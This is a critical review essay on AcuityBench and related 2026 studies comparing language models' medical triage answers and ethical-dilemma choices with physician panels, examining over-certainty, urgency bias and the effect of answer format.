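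Pooling can also make models that never vary their answers look like a varied panel. If one model always answers B for the fainting man and two others always answer C, their separate JSDs average 0.297. When their answers are pooled, one third are B and two thirds are C, and the JSD drops to 0.121, although no model has shown any uncertainty. The improvement in AcuityBench therefore shows that the three models disagree with each other on some cases, but not whether any one of them varies its own answers.

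Three models may also not provide three independent opinions. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a conversation between a nurse and a patient a few turns at a time and asked for a triage level at each stage. The models agreed with each other more than with the correct label, and their predictions clustered on the middle levels. If models share mistakes in this way, adding more models to a panel provides less new information than adding physicians would.

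### The lean towards urgency

The pooled model answers were on average 0.320 levels more urgent than the physicians' votes. The panels' medians averaged about midway between B and C, so the typical model answer was close to C. The 0.320-level shift accounts for less than half of the pool's W-1 of 0.738. If every vote had to move to a more urgent level to match the models, W-1 would equal the average shift. The higher W-1 means that many votes would also have to move to a less urgent level. This happens when the models' answers are less spread out than the panel's, or when they are less urgent than the panel's on some cases and more urgent on others.

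The ambiguous cases have no agreed label to exceed, so an upward shift on them is not strictly over-triage. The shift also doesn't seem to be specific to ambiguity. On the clear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-triaged 18.2% and under-triaged 2.5%, while GPT-5.4 over-triaged 14.2% and under-triaged 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 was nearly balanced (7.7% and 7.1%). About half of the clear cases had D, the most urgent level, as their reference label, so they could not be over-triaged. Among the rest, Gemini 2.5 Pro over-triaged about 36%. At least one of the three pooled models therefore has a strong tendency to over-triage even when the case is clear. That tendency could still be sensible if missing an emergency does more harm than an unnecessary visit.

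In a later comparison, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians and five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether to manage the problem at home, whether to see a clinician in person, and whether to order a test or referral. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, which is similar to the earlier result despite the different questions. DeepSeek-R1-32B often recommended care that patients did not need, but it also withheld care that they did need.

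The reference answer in that study was the majority vote of three physicians, which discards the spread in physicians' answers that AcuityBench is designed to keep. It also somewhat favours the physicians, because their own votes helped set it. But Gourabathina and colleagues used different models, different physicians and mostly different cases, so the upward lean is less likely to be specific to AcuityBench's panel.

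### Putting a model on the panel

Distances are hard to translate into consequences, so Linzmayer and colleagues tried a more practical measure. They replaced one physician's vote with the model's most frequent answer, recalculated the panel's median label, then restored the vote and did the same for the next physician.

The fainting man's panel voted A|B, B, C, C and D, so its median is C. A model that answers B lowers the median to B in three of the five swaps. A model that answers C or D never moves it, because a C vote stays in the middle whichever physician the model replaces. The test therefore measures a model's influence on the median, not its distance from the panel, and would show no effect from a model that sent this man to the emergency department every time.

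Across the ambiguous cases, replacing a physician with a model changed the median triage level in 31.7% (GPT-5.4) to 38.6% (Qwen 2.5 7B) of swaps. The average change, including swaps that had no effect, was 0.27 to 0.36 levels. These figures mean little without knowing how often swapping in a different physician would have changed the median, which Linzmayer and colleagues do not report.

A rough calculation suggests that replacing one physician with another would also change the median fairly often. Suppose five physicians each choose one level, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 for A to D, and a sixth physician drawn in the same way replaces one of them. The median changes 22% of the time, or 30% if all four levels are equally likely. Boundary labels would probably raise both figures, because they allow the median to move by half a level. The models' rates are somewhat higher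 than these, but quite possibly most of the changes they cause would also occur with any new physician.

The change in alpha also needs to be compared with the change a new physician would produce. Every model raised the panel's agreement when it replaced a physician, by amounts ranging from almost zero for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.096 for GPT-5-mini. Linzmayer and colleagues treat a larger rise as a sign that the model behaves more like a member of the panel. But these cases are in the ambiguous set because these particular physicians disagreed, so replacing any of them with someone new would probably raise agreement. The model's vote is also the most frequent of five answers, which makes it steadier than a physician's single reading. If a new physician would raise alpha by 0.05, for example, then Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B fit in worse than a human replacement and GPT-5-mini fits in better.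 Without a measured value for a new physician, the ranking of the models is more informative than the size of any one rise.

### Why 91.2% and 8.3% are not comparable

In AcuityBench's most striking evidence of over-certainty, the three pooled models reached a majority on one level in 198 of the 217 ambiguous cases (91.2%), while the physicians showed "comparably low entropy" in 18 (8.3%). The first figure is eleven times the second, but for several reasons this doesn't mean that the models were certain eleven times as often as the physicians.

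The two percentages measure different things. A majority needs only eight answers out of fifteen. If the other seven split three, two and two, the entropy is 1.72 bits, not far below the maximum of 2, so a case can have a majority answer without having low entropy. Linzmayer and colleagues do not state the entropy threshold they applied to the physicians, so readers cannot tell how many of the 198 cases would meet it.

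A majority of physicians can also agree on a case that AcuityBench calls ambiguous. If five physicians vote C, C, C, C and A, six of the ten pairs of votes agree and the other four are two levels apart. The mean squared distance is 16/10, or 1.6, which is more than twice the threshold, so the case counts as ambiguous although 80% of the panel chose the same level. Votes of C, C, C, B and A have the same mean and a 60% majority. In 165 of the 217 cases, one label had more votes than any other, so outright majorities among the physicians may have been fairly common. The physicians' majority rate, which is the figure to compare with 91.2%, could be many times higher than 8.3%.

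The selection rule also limits how low the physicians' entropy can go. It excludes cases where the panel was unanimous or split between two neighbouring levels. The lowest possible entropy for a remaining panel is 0.72 bits, from answers such as C, C, C, C and A. Any threshold below that would have given the physicians a rate of zero. The models had no such limit and could answer unanimously on every case.

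Some cases will have entered the set by chance. Suppose 95% of emergency physicians would answer C to some message and 5% would answer A. A panel of five would include at least one physician who answers A 23% of the time, and a single A vote among Cs is enough to make the case ambiguous. A second panel rating the same message would be unanimous for C 77% of the time. A model that answered C all fifteen times would look badly over-certain compared with the first panel but reasonable compared with a unanimous second panel. It is unknown how many of the 217 cases are like this.

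Pooling distorts the models' side of the comparison. If each of the three models always repeats itself, the pool has a majority whenever two of them agree, because ten of the fifteen answers then match. The majority rate in that situation measures agreement between models and contains no information about how sure each one is. Physicians would do well on the same test. Draw three of them at random from a population that splits 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, let each repeat the same vote five times, and the fifteen votes contain a majority 70% of the time:

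1 − 6 × (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.70

The sum in brackets covers the four ways of choosing three different levels, and the 6 accounts for the order of the physicians. Fifteen separate physicians from the same population would produce a majority only 27% of the time. When physicians split between just two levels, such as A and C, any three of them contain a majority. A rate of 91.2% is still above 70%, but by much less than it is above 8.3%.

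The different sets of labels add a further bias, because physicians could choose a boundary label such as A|B, while the models had to choose a single level. Physicians must have used boundary labels often, since even the panel's median was one in 75 of the 217 cases. Splitting such a vote between two levels tends to raise the measured entropy. For the fainting man, the panel's entropy is 1.85 bits with one physician's A|B vote split in half. If that physician had been forced to choose, the entropy would have been 1.52 bits with B and 1.92 bits with A, an average of 1.72. The effect is modest for one boundary vote and would be larger for several.

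The physicians had at most five votes while the models had up to fifteen answers, and this difference in sample size biases the comparison in the opposite direction. With equal numbers, the models' answers would probably look even more concentrated. This bias is unlikely to outweigh the others, but nobody has measured any of them on the actual votes.

### What survives, and a fairer test

The pooled result still makes it probable that the three models, taken together and as available in April 2026, were over-certain. Physicians gave answers at least two levels apart on every case, yet in 198 of 217 cases most of the fifteen model answers fell on a single level. That rate would be surprisingly high if the models' answers were random draws from physician opinion, unless a majority of physicians favored the same level in most cases. The size of the over-certainty is unknown, and the factor of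 eleven is not a reliable estimate of it.

The evidence of over-certainty is weaker for individual models. When eight of the fifteen answers fall on one level, at least one of the three models must have chosen that level at least three times out of five. This is weak evidence of certainty, because five random draws in the fainting man's proportions would contain a majority 55% of the time. For the nine models outside the pool, the distances are the only evidence. It would not be surprising if most of the twelve models were over-certain, but AcuityBench has not shown this for each of them. Linzmayer and colleagues write as if it had.

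Much of the doubt could be removed without recruiting new physicians. The models have already answered each of the rated consensus cases five times. Anyone with the raw answers could calculate the entropy of each model's answers and of the panel's votes over all 667 rated cases, which were not selected for disagreement. For each case, this would compare five answers per model with at most five physician votes, using the same formula for both. A majority rate calculated the same way for models and physicians would serve as a check. If the models' entropy were clearly lower over the whole collection, the finding would no longer depend on the selection rule.

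Findings about the ambiguous cases specifically require a second panel of physicians. Having five new physicians rate each of the 217 cases would take 1,085 ratings, about a third of the original effort. The first panel's votes would still determine which cases are ambiguous, but the models would be compared only with the second panel. The new ratings would also provide the missing baseline for the substitution test, since a new physician could replace one from the first panel just as a model did. Models and physicians should choose from the same labels, so either the models should be given A|B, B|C and C|D, or the physicians should be asked to choose a single level.

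Even this design would measure only how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays exactly the same. Gourabathina and colleagues changed how patients described themselves while trying to keep the clinical facts fixed. GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority 91.7% of the time on the original texts, compared with 90.5% for the physicians themselves. Its agreement fell by about ten percentage points when the patient wrote in a more colourful and emotional style.

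A rewrite might have changed a clinical fact by accident, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer had stayed the same. Averaged over the different rewrites, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while accuracy fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. A model could thus answer C five times out of five to one version of a message and D five times out of five to another. Its measured entropy would be zero for both versions, although its advice depended on the patient's tone. A test that repeats identical prompts cannot detect this variation, which does not resemble physicians' disagreement and would be no reason to trust a model more.

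### Stated limits and newer models

Linzmayer and colleagues warn that the results apply to a defined written task, not to any particular population of patients. They recorded the dates of their queries because companies can change a model without renaming it, so repeating the test later might give different results. The benchmark contains no patient outcomes, so when the panel splits between B and D and a model always answers C, the data cannot show which answer was best for the patient.

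As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published rerun of the 217 cases on models released since April, though several newer benchmarks test related questions. *CARE-Bench* (2026) scored eleven models on triage conversations with patients. When given instructions on how to do the task, the models chose the right level in 66.9% of rounds when they had sufficient information and in only 33.5% when they did not. This is consistent with missing facts causing much of the difficulty, but the scores measure agreement with a reference label, not with a spread of opinion. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) used 62 CARE-Bench cases to study calibration, meaning whether models' stated probabilities match their accuracy. It also relied on reference labels, and no new clinicians reviewed the cases.

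Two other benchmarks reward models for recognising unclear cases. *PSEBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify which hospital incidents are reportable safety events. The reporting policy does not settle some of these incidents, and the correct response is to refer them to a person. GPT-5.5 did so for 79.7% of the unclear incidents and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 74.0%, compared with 12.8% for the older GPT-5 and at most 3.6% for any model specialised for medicine. Most models classified the unclear incidents as reportable, which resembles the tendency towards higher urgency ratings in AcuityBench.

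In Scale Labs' *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), AI agents search hospital records to answer audit questions, and "medically ambiguous" is one of four permitted verdicts. GPT-5.4, one of the three models in AcuityBench's pool, scored 0.500 on that verdict. The newer GPT-5.6-Sol scored 0.609, Opus 5 scored 0.667 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.333. Some newer models are evidently better at recognising an ambiguous case when they are allowed to answer that it is ambiguous. AcuityBench's prompt required models to pick one of four letters, even if they recognised the ambiguity.

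## What changes when models see the physicians' votes or answer in their own words

Linzmayer and colleagues tested what models could express beyond the single-letter answer used in AcuityBench. They gave GPT-5.4 the physicians' votes and asked it to explain the disagreement, and they let all twelve models answer in ordinary prose. Other researchers have argued over whether forcing a choice between four letters caused the alarming triage errors reported for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service.

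### Giving GPT-5.4 the votes

Linzmayer and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the text of each of the 217 ambiguous cases, followed by the panel's votes. They asked it to reason briefly, name the question or missing fact that separated the competing labels, and choose one letter. They compared this letter with the model's most frequent answer in its original five runs, when it had not seen the votes.

The letter changed in 70 cases (32.3%). It became more urgent in 31 and less urgent in 39, so the overall mix hardly moved:

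| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the votes | 33 | 24 | 113 | 47 |
| With the votes | 35 | 25 | 114 | 43 |

In 77 of the 165 cases with a single most popular label (46.7%), GPT-5.4 chose something else. Linzmayer and colleagues take this as a sign that it responded to the reasons for the disagreement instead of counting votes.

That may be right, but it is hard to tell because Linzmayer and colleagues do not report how often the model's original answers had differed from the most popular label. If the answers had differed in 100 of the 165 cases, the votes moved the model closer to the physicians, but if they had differed in 60, the votes moved it further away.

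Some of the 70 changes probably had nothing to do with the physicians' votes, because the second round also used a different prompt and different settings. The study did not test the new prompt without the votes. The first round used five runs at a temperature of 1, while the second used a single run at a temperature of 0 and asked for written reasoning. Where the original answers had split three to two, a fresh run could easily produce the other letter.

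Linzmayer and colleagues also see a pattern in the direction of the changes. When the panel's votes spanned two levels, 23 changes were downward and 12 upward, while in cases spanning the whole scale, 8 were downward and 12 upward. These counts are too small to be strong evidence of a pattern. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 12 would occur about 9% of the time, and one at least as uneven as the overall 39 to 31 about 40% of the time.

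### An outside physician's view of the explanations

An emergency physician who had not served on the panel then reviewed 20 cases in which the votes ranged from A to D and GPT-5.4 had changed its letter. Only 20 cases met both conditions, so the review appears to have covered all of them. For each case, the physician read the case and the votes, chose a label and wrote down where the uncertainty lay before seeing GPT-5.4's account of it. The physician then rated that account from 1 to 5, without knowing that a model had written it.

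The physician's ratings of the explanations averaged 4.75, with fifteen 5s and five 4s, even though the physician agreed with GPT-5.4's letter in only 10 of the 20 cases. The physician agreed with the panel's median in only 6.

One of these cases was a Reddit post about unequal pupils after a blow to the head. Unequal pupils can mean bleeding inside the skull, but some healthy people have always had them. GPT-5.4 wrote that the answer depended on whether the difference was new, and that pupils which stayed unequal or got worse would be a reason to go to the emergency department, especially with vomiting or a severe headache. It chose A, which was also the panel's median. The reviewer rated the explanation 5 and chose D.

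In another post, a woman had walked through a doorway and might have been exposed to a bat. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms appear, but prompt vaccination prevents it. GPT-5.4 wrote that the decision depended on whether the bat could plausibly have touched her, and chose D. The reviewer again gave the explanation a 5, but chose A. The panel's median was C|D.

Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that such disagreements usually reflect different thresholds for action. However, GPT-5.4 was less cautious than the reviewer about the pupils and more cautious about the bat, so a general difference in risk tolerance cannot explain both cases. The reviewer may have thought contact with the bat very unlikely and a bleed fairly likely. In both cases, the model and the reviewer broadly agreed on which fact was missing but disagreed about what to do without it. Asking the patient whether an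 old photograph shows the same pupils might have been more useful than either letter.

I would not put much weight on the 4.75.

The ratings come from one reviewer, who used only the top two points of the scale and had no other explanations to compare them with. GPT-5.4 had also been given the votes, which showed that it had to explain what separated A from D. An answer such as "it depends whether this is harmless or serious, and whether any warning signs are present" would fit many messages to a doctor. A stronger test would have mixed in explanations from physicians, a weaker model and GPT-5.4 without the votes.

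The agreement figures are also imprecise. Ten matches out of 20 are compatible with a true rate between about 27% and 73%, so GPT-5.4's lead over the panel's median could be chance. The review covered only cases where the model had changed its letter, and these may be the cases on which it was least settled.

### Inventing disagreement

GPT-5.4 might have found uncertainty only because the prompt indicated it. To test this, Linzmayer and colleagues took 40 cases on which the physicians had all agreed, 20 emergencies and 20 suitable for home care. They replaced the real votes with widely split votes from ambiguous cases, always keeping at least one vote for the correct label.

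GPT-5.4 chose the correct label in 14 of the 20 emergencies and 18 of the 20 home-care cases. It lowered five emergencies to C and one to A, and raised two home-care cases to C. Linzmayer and colleagues conclude that the content of the case mattered more than the votes, which influenced the model where the description left gaps.

They do not report how GPT-5.4 did on the same 40 cases without false votes, but its earlier results allow a rough comparison. In the standard test, it under-triaged 8.5% of the 527 clear cases, or about 45. Even if all of those were emergencies, it would have missed only 17% of the 262 emergencies. With false votes, it missed 30%, on cases that should have been easier than average because the physicians were unanimous. With 20 cases, the difference could be due to chance, but the false votes probably made it somewhat less accurate.

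Being swayed a little is defensible, since disagreement among five emergency physicians is evidence that a case is less clear than it looks. Lowering an emergency to A is harder to defend.

The test also left out the explanations. The prompt required GPT-5.4 to say where the uncertainty lay in all 40 cases, including those with no real disagreement to explain. Linzmayer and colleagues read its reasoning only where the label was wrong. If the explanations for the other cases were just as persuasive, the reviewer's high ratings would mostly show that GPT-5.4 can find a plausible reason for any set of votes. The same reviewer could have settled this by rating both sets of explanations side by side.

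### Letters and ordinary replies

In the other format change, the twelve models answered the clear cases without being asked for a label. They received the forum posts and health conversations unchanged, and the vignettes and portal messages with a short question about urgency added.

Another model, GPT-4.1, then read each reply and assigned it a letter. Its instructions were to judge the main recommendation by where the patient should go, how soon, and how directly and prominently the reply recommended emergency care. A reply counted as D only if it clearly referred the patient to emergency care as a main recommendation. A reply that recommended care only if symptoms got worse counted as A.

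To validate this judge, two researchers labelled 132 replies without seeing the letters it had assigned. The judge agreed with one of them 74.8% of the time and with the other 83.8%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 73.3% of the time. These figures exclude replies that either member of a pair marked unclear. One researcher marked one reply unclear and the other marked 15, so they differed on whether a reply gave a clear level even though they used the same rubric. The judge did not consistently lean towards lower urgency.

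The table gives the share of clear cases that a model got right, over-triaged and under-triaged, first when it answered with a letter and then when it answered with an ordinary reply.

| Model | Right | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% → 71.9% | 7.7% → 2.5% | 7.1% → 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.3% → 76.7% | 18.2% → 6.8% | 2.5% → 16.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% → 77.2% | 14.2% → 4.9% | 8.5% → 17.8% |
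| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% → 78.0% | 25.1% → 8.0% | 4.2% → 14.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% → 61.9% | 31.3% → 2.5% | 15.4% → 35.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 70.6% → 71.5% | 17.9% → 4.7% | 11.5% → 23.8% |

(Linzmayer and colleagues give slightly different figures for Claude Opus 4.7's replies in another table, with 72.7% right.)

When models answered in their own words instead of choosing a letter, average accuracy barely changed, but over-triage fell and under-triage rose for every model. When a model's letter and its written reply differed, the reply was less urgent 91% of the time, averaged across models. GPT-5.4 got the same share of cases right in both formats, but its under-triage doubled.

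Random misreading by the judge would not produce this pattern. Random errors would lower the levels somewhat overall, because about half of the clear cases were emergencies, which can only be misread as less urgent. But they would also have raised the level of many home-care cases, and over-triage instead fell by about three quarters.

The scoring rule is a more serious concern. Linzmayer and colleagues report that models often suggest calling a doctor or going to urgent care first, then list the signs that should send the patient to the emergency department. The judge scores the first part. A patient who already has one of the listed signs might read the second part and go to the hospital, while another might stop after the first part. The two researchers who checked the judge applied the same rule, so their agreement with it doesn't show which reading is more common among patients.

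Some replies may not give a triage level. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) included a version of its test in which the chatbots gave a one-sentence recommendation without the A to D definitions. Its judge could record that a reply recommended a medical assessment but did not say when. AcuityBench's judge, by contrast, had to pick one of four letters, much as the models did in the standard test.

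More recent models still sometimes give advice that is not urgent enough. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 150 responses from each of three models to respiratory questions. On high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. The results do not include the same questions with lettered answer choices, so they cannot show how much the format contributed to the under-triage.

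### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health in January 2026, the month it launched. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, they reported that it under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. The test attracted wide press coverage. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results, and varied the patient's race, sex and obstacles to care, and whether someone else had commented on the symptoms. This gave 960 prompts, each sent once.

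The prompt appears in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). It required the model to rely only on the information in the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, choose "ONE letter only" from A to D, and state its confidence. The model had to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

The 51.6% error rate represents 33 errors in 64 answers, all about two conditions: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. In the *Peer Review File* (2026), an anonymous reviewer objected that the variations had hardly affected the answers and that the 960 prompts therefore did not amount to 960 separate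 tests.

The explanations that came with the wrong letters often identified the danger, which the letters alone did not convey. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health wrote that the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor ventilation, but it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and chose C. One explanation for the ketoacidosis case advised the patient to seek emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed.

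Half of the vignettes were "edge cases", for which the researchers accepted either of two neighbouring levels. One described a swollen calf after a long flight, similar to the invented case of the woman with the sore calf, and both C and D counted as correct. ChatGPT Health's answers to edge cases were within the accepted range 96% of the time. When C and D were both acceptable, it chose C, the less urgent level, 72.7% of the time, whereas the pooled models in AcuityBench leaned towards urgency.

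The letters it chose also rarely changed on these cases. When nobody else had commented on the symptoms, changing the other details moved the letter away from the baseline answer in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%). Adding a comment, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, raised this to 32 of 240 (13.3%). Comments had no significant effect on under-triage in the clear cases.

Ramaswamy and colleagues summarise this as the effect of family or friends playing symptoms down, with most shifts towards less urgent care. However, their methods describe the comments as either false reassurance or false alarm. Of the 40 shifts, including the eight without any comment, 21 were towards less urgent care, barely more than half. The experiment shows that another person's opinion can change the triage letter, but the published figures do not isolate the effect of reassurance. Of the 32 shifts that followed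 a comment, 30 stayed within the accepted range.

These shifts suggest that, in some edge cases, the models only slightly favored one letter over another, so a passing remark was enough to change the answer. If so, their consistent answers hid some indecision. But most of the letters did not change, and for those the experiment cannot show whether the preference was firm or weak.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blamed much of the under-triage on forcing models to answer with a letter. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on their own set of 17 scenarios, written by language models under a clinician's direction. Accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models answered a patient-style message freely.

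The study's most striking result came from the asthma scenario, which each model answered 25 times in each format with the same clinical content. When forced to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it all 25 times. Both Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

This shows that having to answer with a letter can lead a model to choose C when it would otherwise advise going to hospital, at least for some models on one scenario. It does not establish that the same happened to ChatGPT Health, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test because it was unavailable in their region. The judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models tested.

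The researchers also tested the original prompts, and the results further complicate the explanation. Those prompts also required the models to answer with a letter, yet GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in all 16 versions of the asthma case. Claude Opus 4.6, which had made no errors on the new asthma scenario, chose it in only 7 of 16. Both tests required a letter, so the wording of the case and the other instructions must matter a good deal. When the researchers removed the exam-style instructions step by step, some models improved and others got worse.

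Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 51.6% depends heavily on how the test was set up, but they do not claim that chatbots necessarily do better with real patients than on vignettes. They describe their work as a partial replication, and it used single messages, so no model could ask a question and get an answer. Requiring a letter answer does not change the urgency of advice in one consistent direction. It made three models' advice less urgent in the asthma scenario, whereas in AcuityBench letter answers were usually more urgent than models' replies in their own words.

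Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. During peer review, a reviewer had asked them to let the model answer openly and then assign triage levels to its replies. They kept the forced choice because it made the answers easy to compare, but acknowledged that it might change how much the model hedged. The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail real patients, but the replication gives no good reason to think the true figure is close to zero.

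### Whether the uncertainty is missing or left out

The quoted explanations show that a model can mention a danger and still choose a letter that doesn't reflect it. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) looked for the point inside three models where the two formats diverge. One of its methods was the linear probe, a simple classifier used here to predict the urgency of the case from a model's internal activity.

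While the models were processing the case, a probe could read urgency from their internal activations about equally well whether they would later choose a letter or write freely. When the models had to choose a letter, urgency became harder to read, and internal features associated with medical content were inactive. This is consistent with a model representing the patient in much the same way in both formats, with the format affecting how it turns that representation into an answer. But the findings are correlational, and they concern urgency. A probe that can detect that C is the probable answer may not be able to detect that D is nearly as likely.

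Conditional advice is weaker evidence of uncertainty than it looks, because a model may sensibly add the same warnings to every reply about a headache, however easy the case is to judge. The warnings would indicate uncertainty about a particular case only if they became more frequent or more prominent where physicians disagree. Linzmayer and colleagues compared letters with replies only on the clear cases, so their results cannot show whether that happens.

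Models probably have some uncertainty that their labels don't show. They can often name the missing fact that matters, but a single-letter answer can't include it. Nobody has shown that they can also predict how divided physicians would be. GPT-5.4 explained disagreements well after the prompt had revealed them, but explaining a known disagreement is much easier than predicting one.

A direct test would be to ask each model, without showing it any votes, how many of 100 emergency physicians would choose each level. Ni and colleagues found that, on non-medical tasks, such questions recovered human disagreement better than repeated sampling did. If the models' estimates were widely spread on the 217 ambiguous cases and narrow on the 450 that the panel agreed on, the four-letter format would be hiding the models' uncertainty. If the estimates were equally narrow on both, a better format would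 not help.

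## Repeated questions and expert panels in other clinical tasks

AcuityBench's evidence of over-certainty comes from one task and one panel, and its most striking figure pools three models. VALUEPRISM, the set of ethical dilemmas that Chandak and colleagues used to compare the values of models and physicians, avoids several of these weaknesses. Physicians and models chose between the same two options, results are reported separately for each model, and the panel's own disagreements were not used to select the cases.

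### Fifty dilemmas with two options each

In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator with severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. She could survive, possibly with grave disability. Her parents want every life-sustaining treatment, while several clinicians worry that further procedures would be disproportionate. The physician must either continue intensive care or remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable. Hospital policy and state law permit both.

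A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed, often because the decision depended more on clinical evidence than on values. Each of the remaining 50 involves a conflict among four values: respecting the patient's wishes, benefiting the patient, avoiding harm, and being fair.

Twenty-five US physicians answered every case once. In 24 cases, neither option received more than 70% of their votes. In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues gave each case to twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, ten times at a temperature of 1. The models replied in prose, and a second model extracted the recommendation from each reply. A human reviewer checked 50 of the replies and agreed with the extracted recommendation every time.

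With two options, entropy runs from 0 to 1 bit. The physicians' median was 0.855 bits, which corresponds to a split of 18 votes to 7. Eleven of the 12 models had a median of zero, so each made the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The median model gave nine or ten matching answers in 82% of cases. Ten random draws from an 18-to-7 split would produce nine or ten matching answers only 18% of the time, so small samples cannot explain the gap.

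The result also held when the researchers changed the test. When they removed the instruction that models had to choose from the prompt for ten of the models, about 99% of replies still recommended one of the two options, and every model's median entropy was still zero. When they reworded the cases, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from their usual answers less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave nine or ten matching answers on 46 of the 50 cases in July 2026, compared with 40 for GPT-5.2.

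Chandak and colleagues also tested whether models' answers vary more on the cases that divide physicians, by correlating each model's entropy with the physicians' entropy across the 50 cases. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 and averaged −0.005. A correlation is hard to detect when a model's entropy is zero on most cases, and with 50 cases, chance alone could produce a correlation as far as 0.28 from zero for a single model. But an average this close to zero makes a strong relationship unlikely. Asking one of these models about the same dilemma ten times would therefore be a poor way to find out whether physicians disagree about it.

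The explanations were less one-sided than the recommendations. On average, they mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting the two sides of each dilemma equally. As with the warnings in triage replies, this does not show that a model can identify contested dilemmas, because it may discuss both sides of every dilemma.

No physician answered the dilemmas twice, and one who always sided with the family might be as consistent as the models.

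A model's consistency matters more if its fixed position is unusual. Chandak and colleagues used the choices to estimate how much weight each model and physician gave to each value. Eight of the twelve models were about as close to the panel's overall weighting as individual physicians were. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave the patient's wishes between 6.1% and 12.8% of the total weight, compared with 43.7% for the panel. These weights depend on judgements about which values each option serves. When physicians relabelled the cases, the value with the most weight changed for six of the twelve models, although the ranking of models by distance from the panel stayed much the same.

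### Why a value conflict differs from a triage decision

The physicians who disagreed about the woman with the sore calf may have done so because some pictured her as breathless and others did not. The dilemmas largely remove this reason for disagreement, because each case states the relevant facts and what the patient or family wants.

Later outcomes can also prove a triage answer wrong. A scan will show whether the woman had a clot, but no later test will settle whether the baby's parents should have had their way. Triage levels also have an order, so a worried physician can move up one level to be safe, whereas Chandak and colleagues wrote their dilemmas to exclude an obvious third option.

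A model that always gives the same answer to a dilemma is applying one set of priorities. Always answering C to a triage message could have the same explanation, but the model could also be making the same assumption about a missing fact each time, or have good clinical grounds for C. VALUEPRISM is some evidence that models also give concentrated answers when physicians' thresholds for action differ. It is weaker evidence about messages that omit an important fact, where a question would often be the better response.

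### Script concordance tests

Medical educators have long tested judgement under uncertainty with script concordance tests. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes them as measuring how closely a candidate's judgements match an expert panel's. Each item gives a short case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information. The candidate rates how the information changes the likelihood of the hypothesis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), with 0 for no change.

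Suppose the hypothesis is that the woman has a clot in her calf, and the new information is that she took up running last week. Of ten experts, five answer −1, four answer 0 and one answers −2. Under the usual scoring rule, the credit for an answer is the number of experts who gave it divided by the number who gave the most common answer. An answer of −1 gets 1 point, 0 gets 0.8 and −2 gets 0.2.

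The panel's spread of answers sets the marks, but a candidate gets no extra credit for matching that spread. Someone who always gives the panel's most popular answer gets full marks, while someone who draws answers in the panel's proportions averages 0.84 on this item. A low score is therefore not evidence of over-certainty. Choosing −2 or +2 often and 0 rarely is better evidence, but it reflects how strongly a model reacts to a new fact, which is different from the entropy of its repeated answers.

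McCoy and colleagues used this method to test language models in a 2025 *NEJM AI* study. PcMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, reports that the study used 750 items from ten collections and compared ten models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Models optimised for reasoning matched or beat the students on several exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians.

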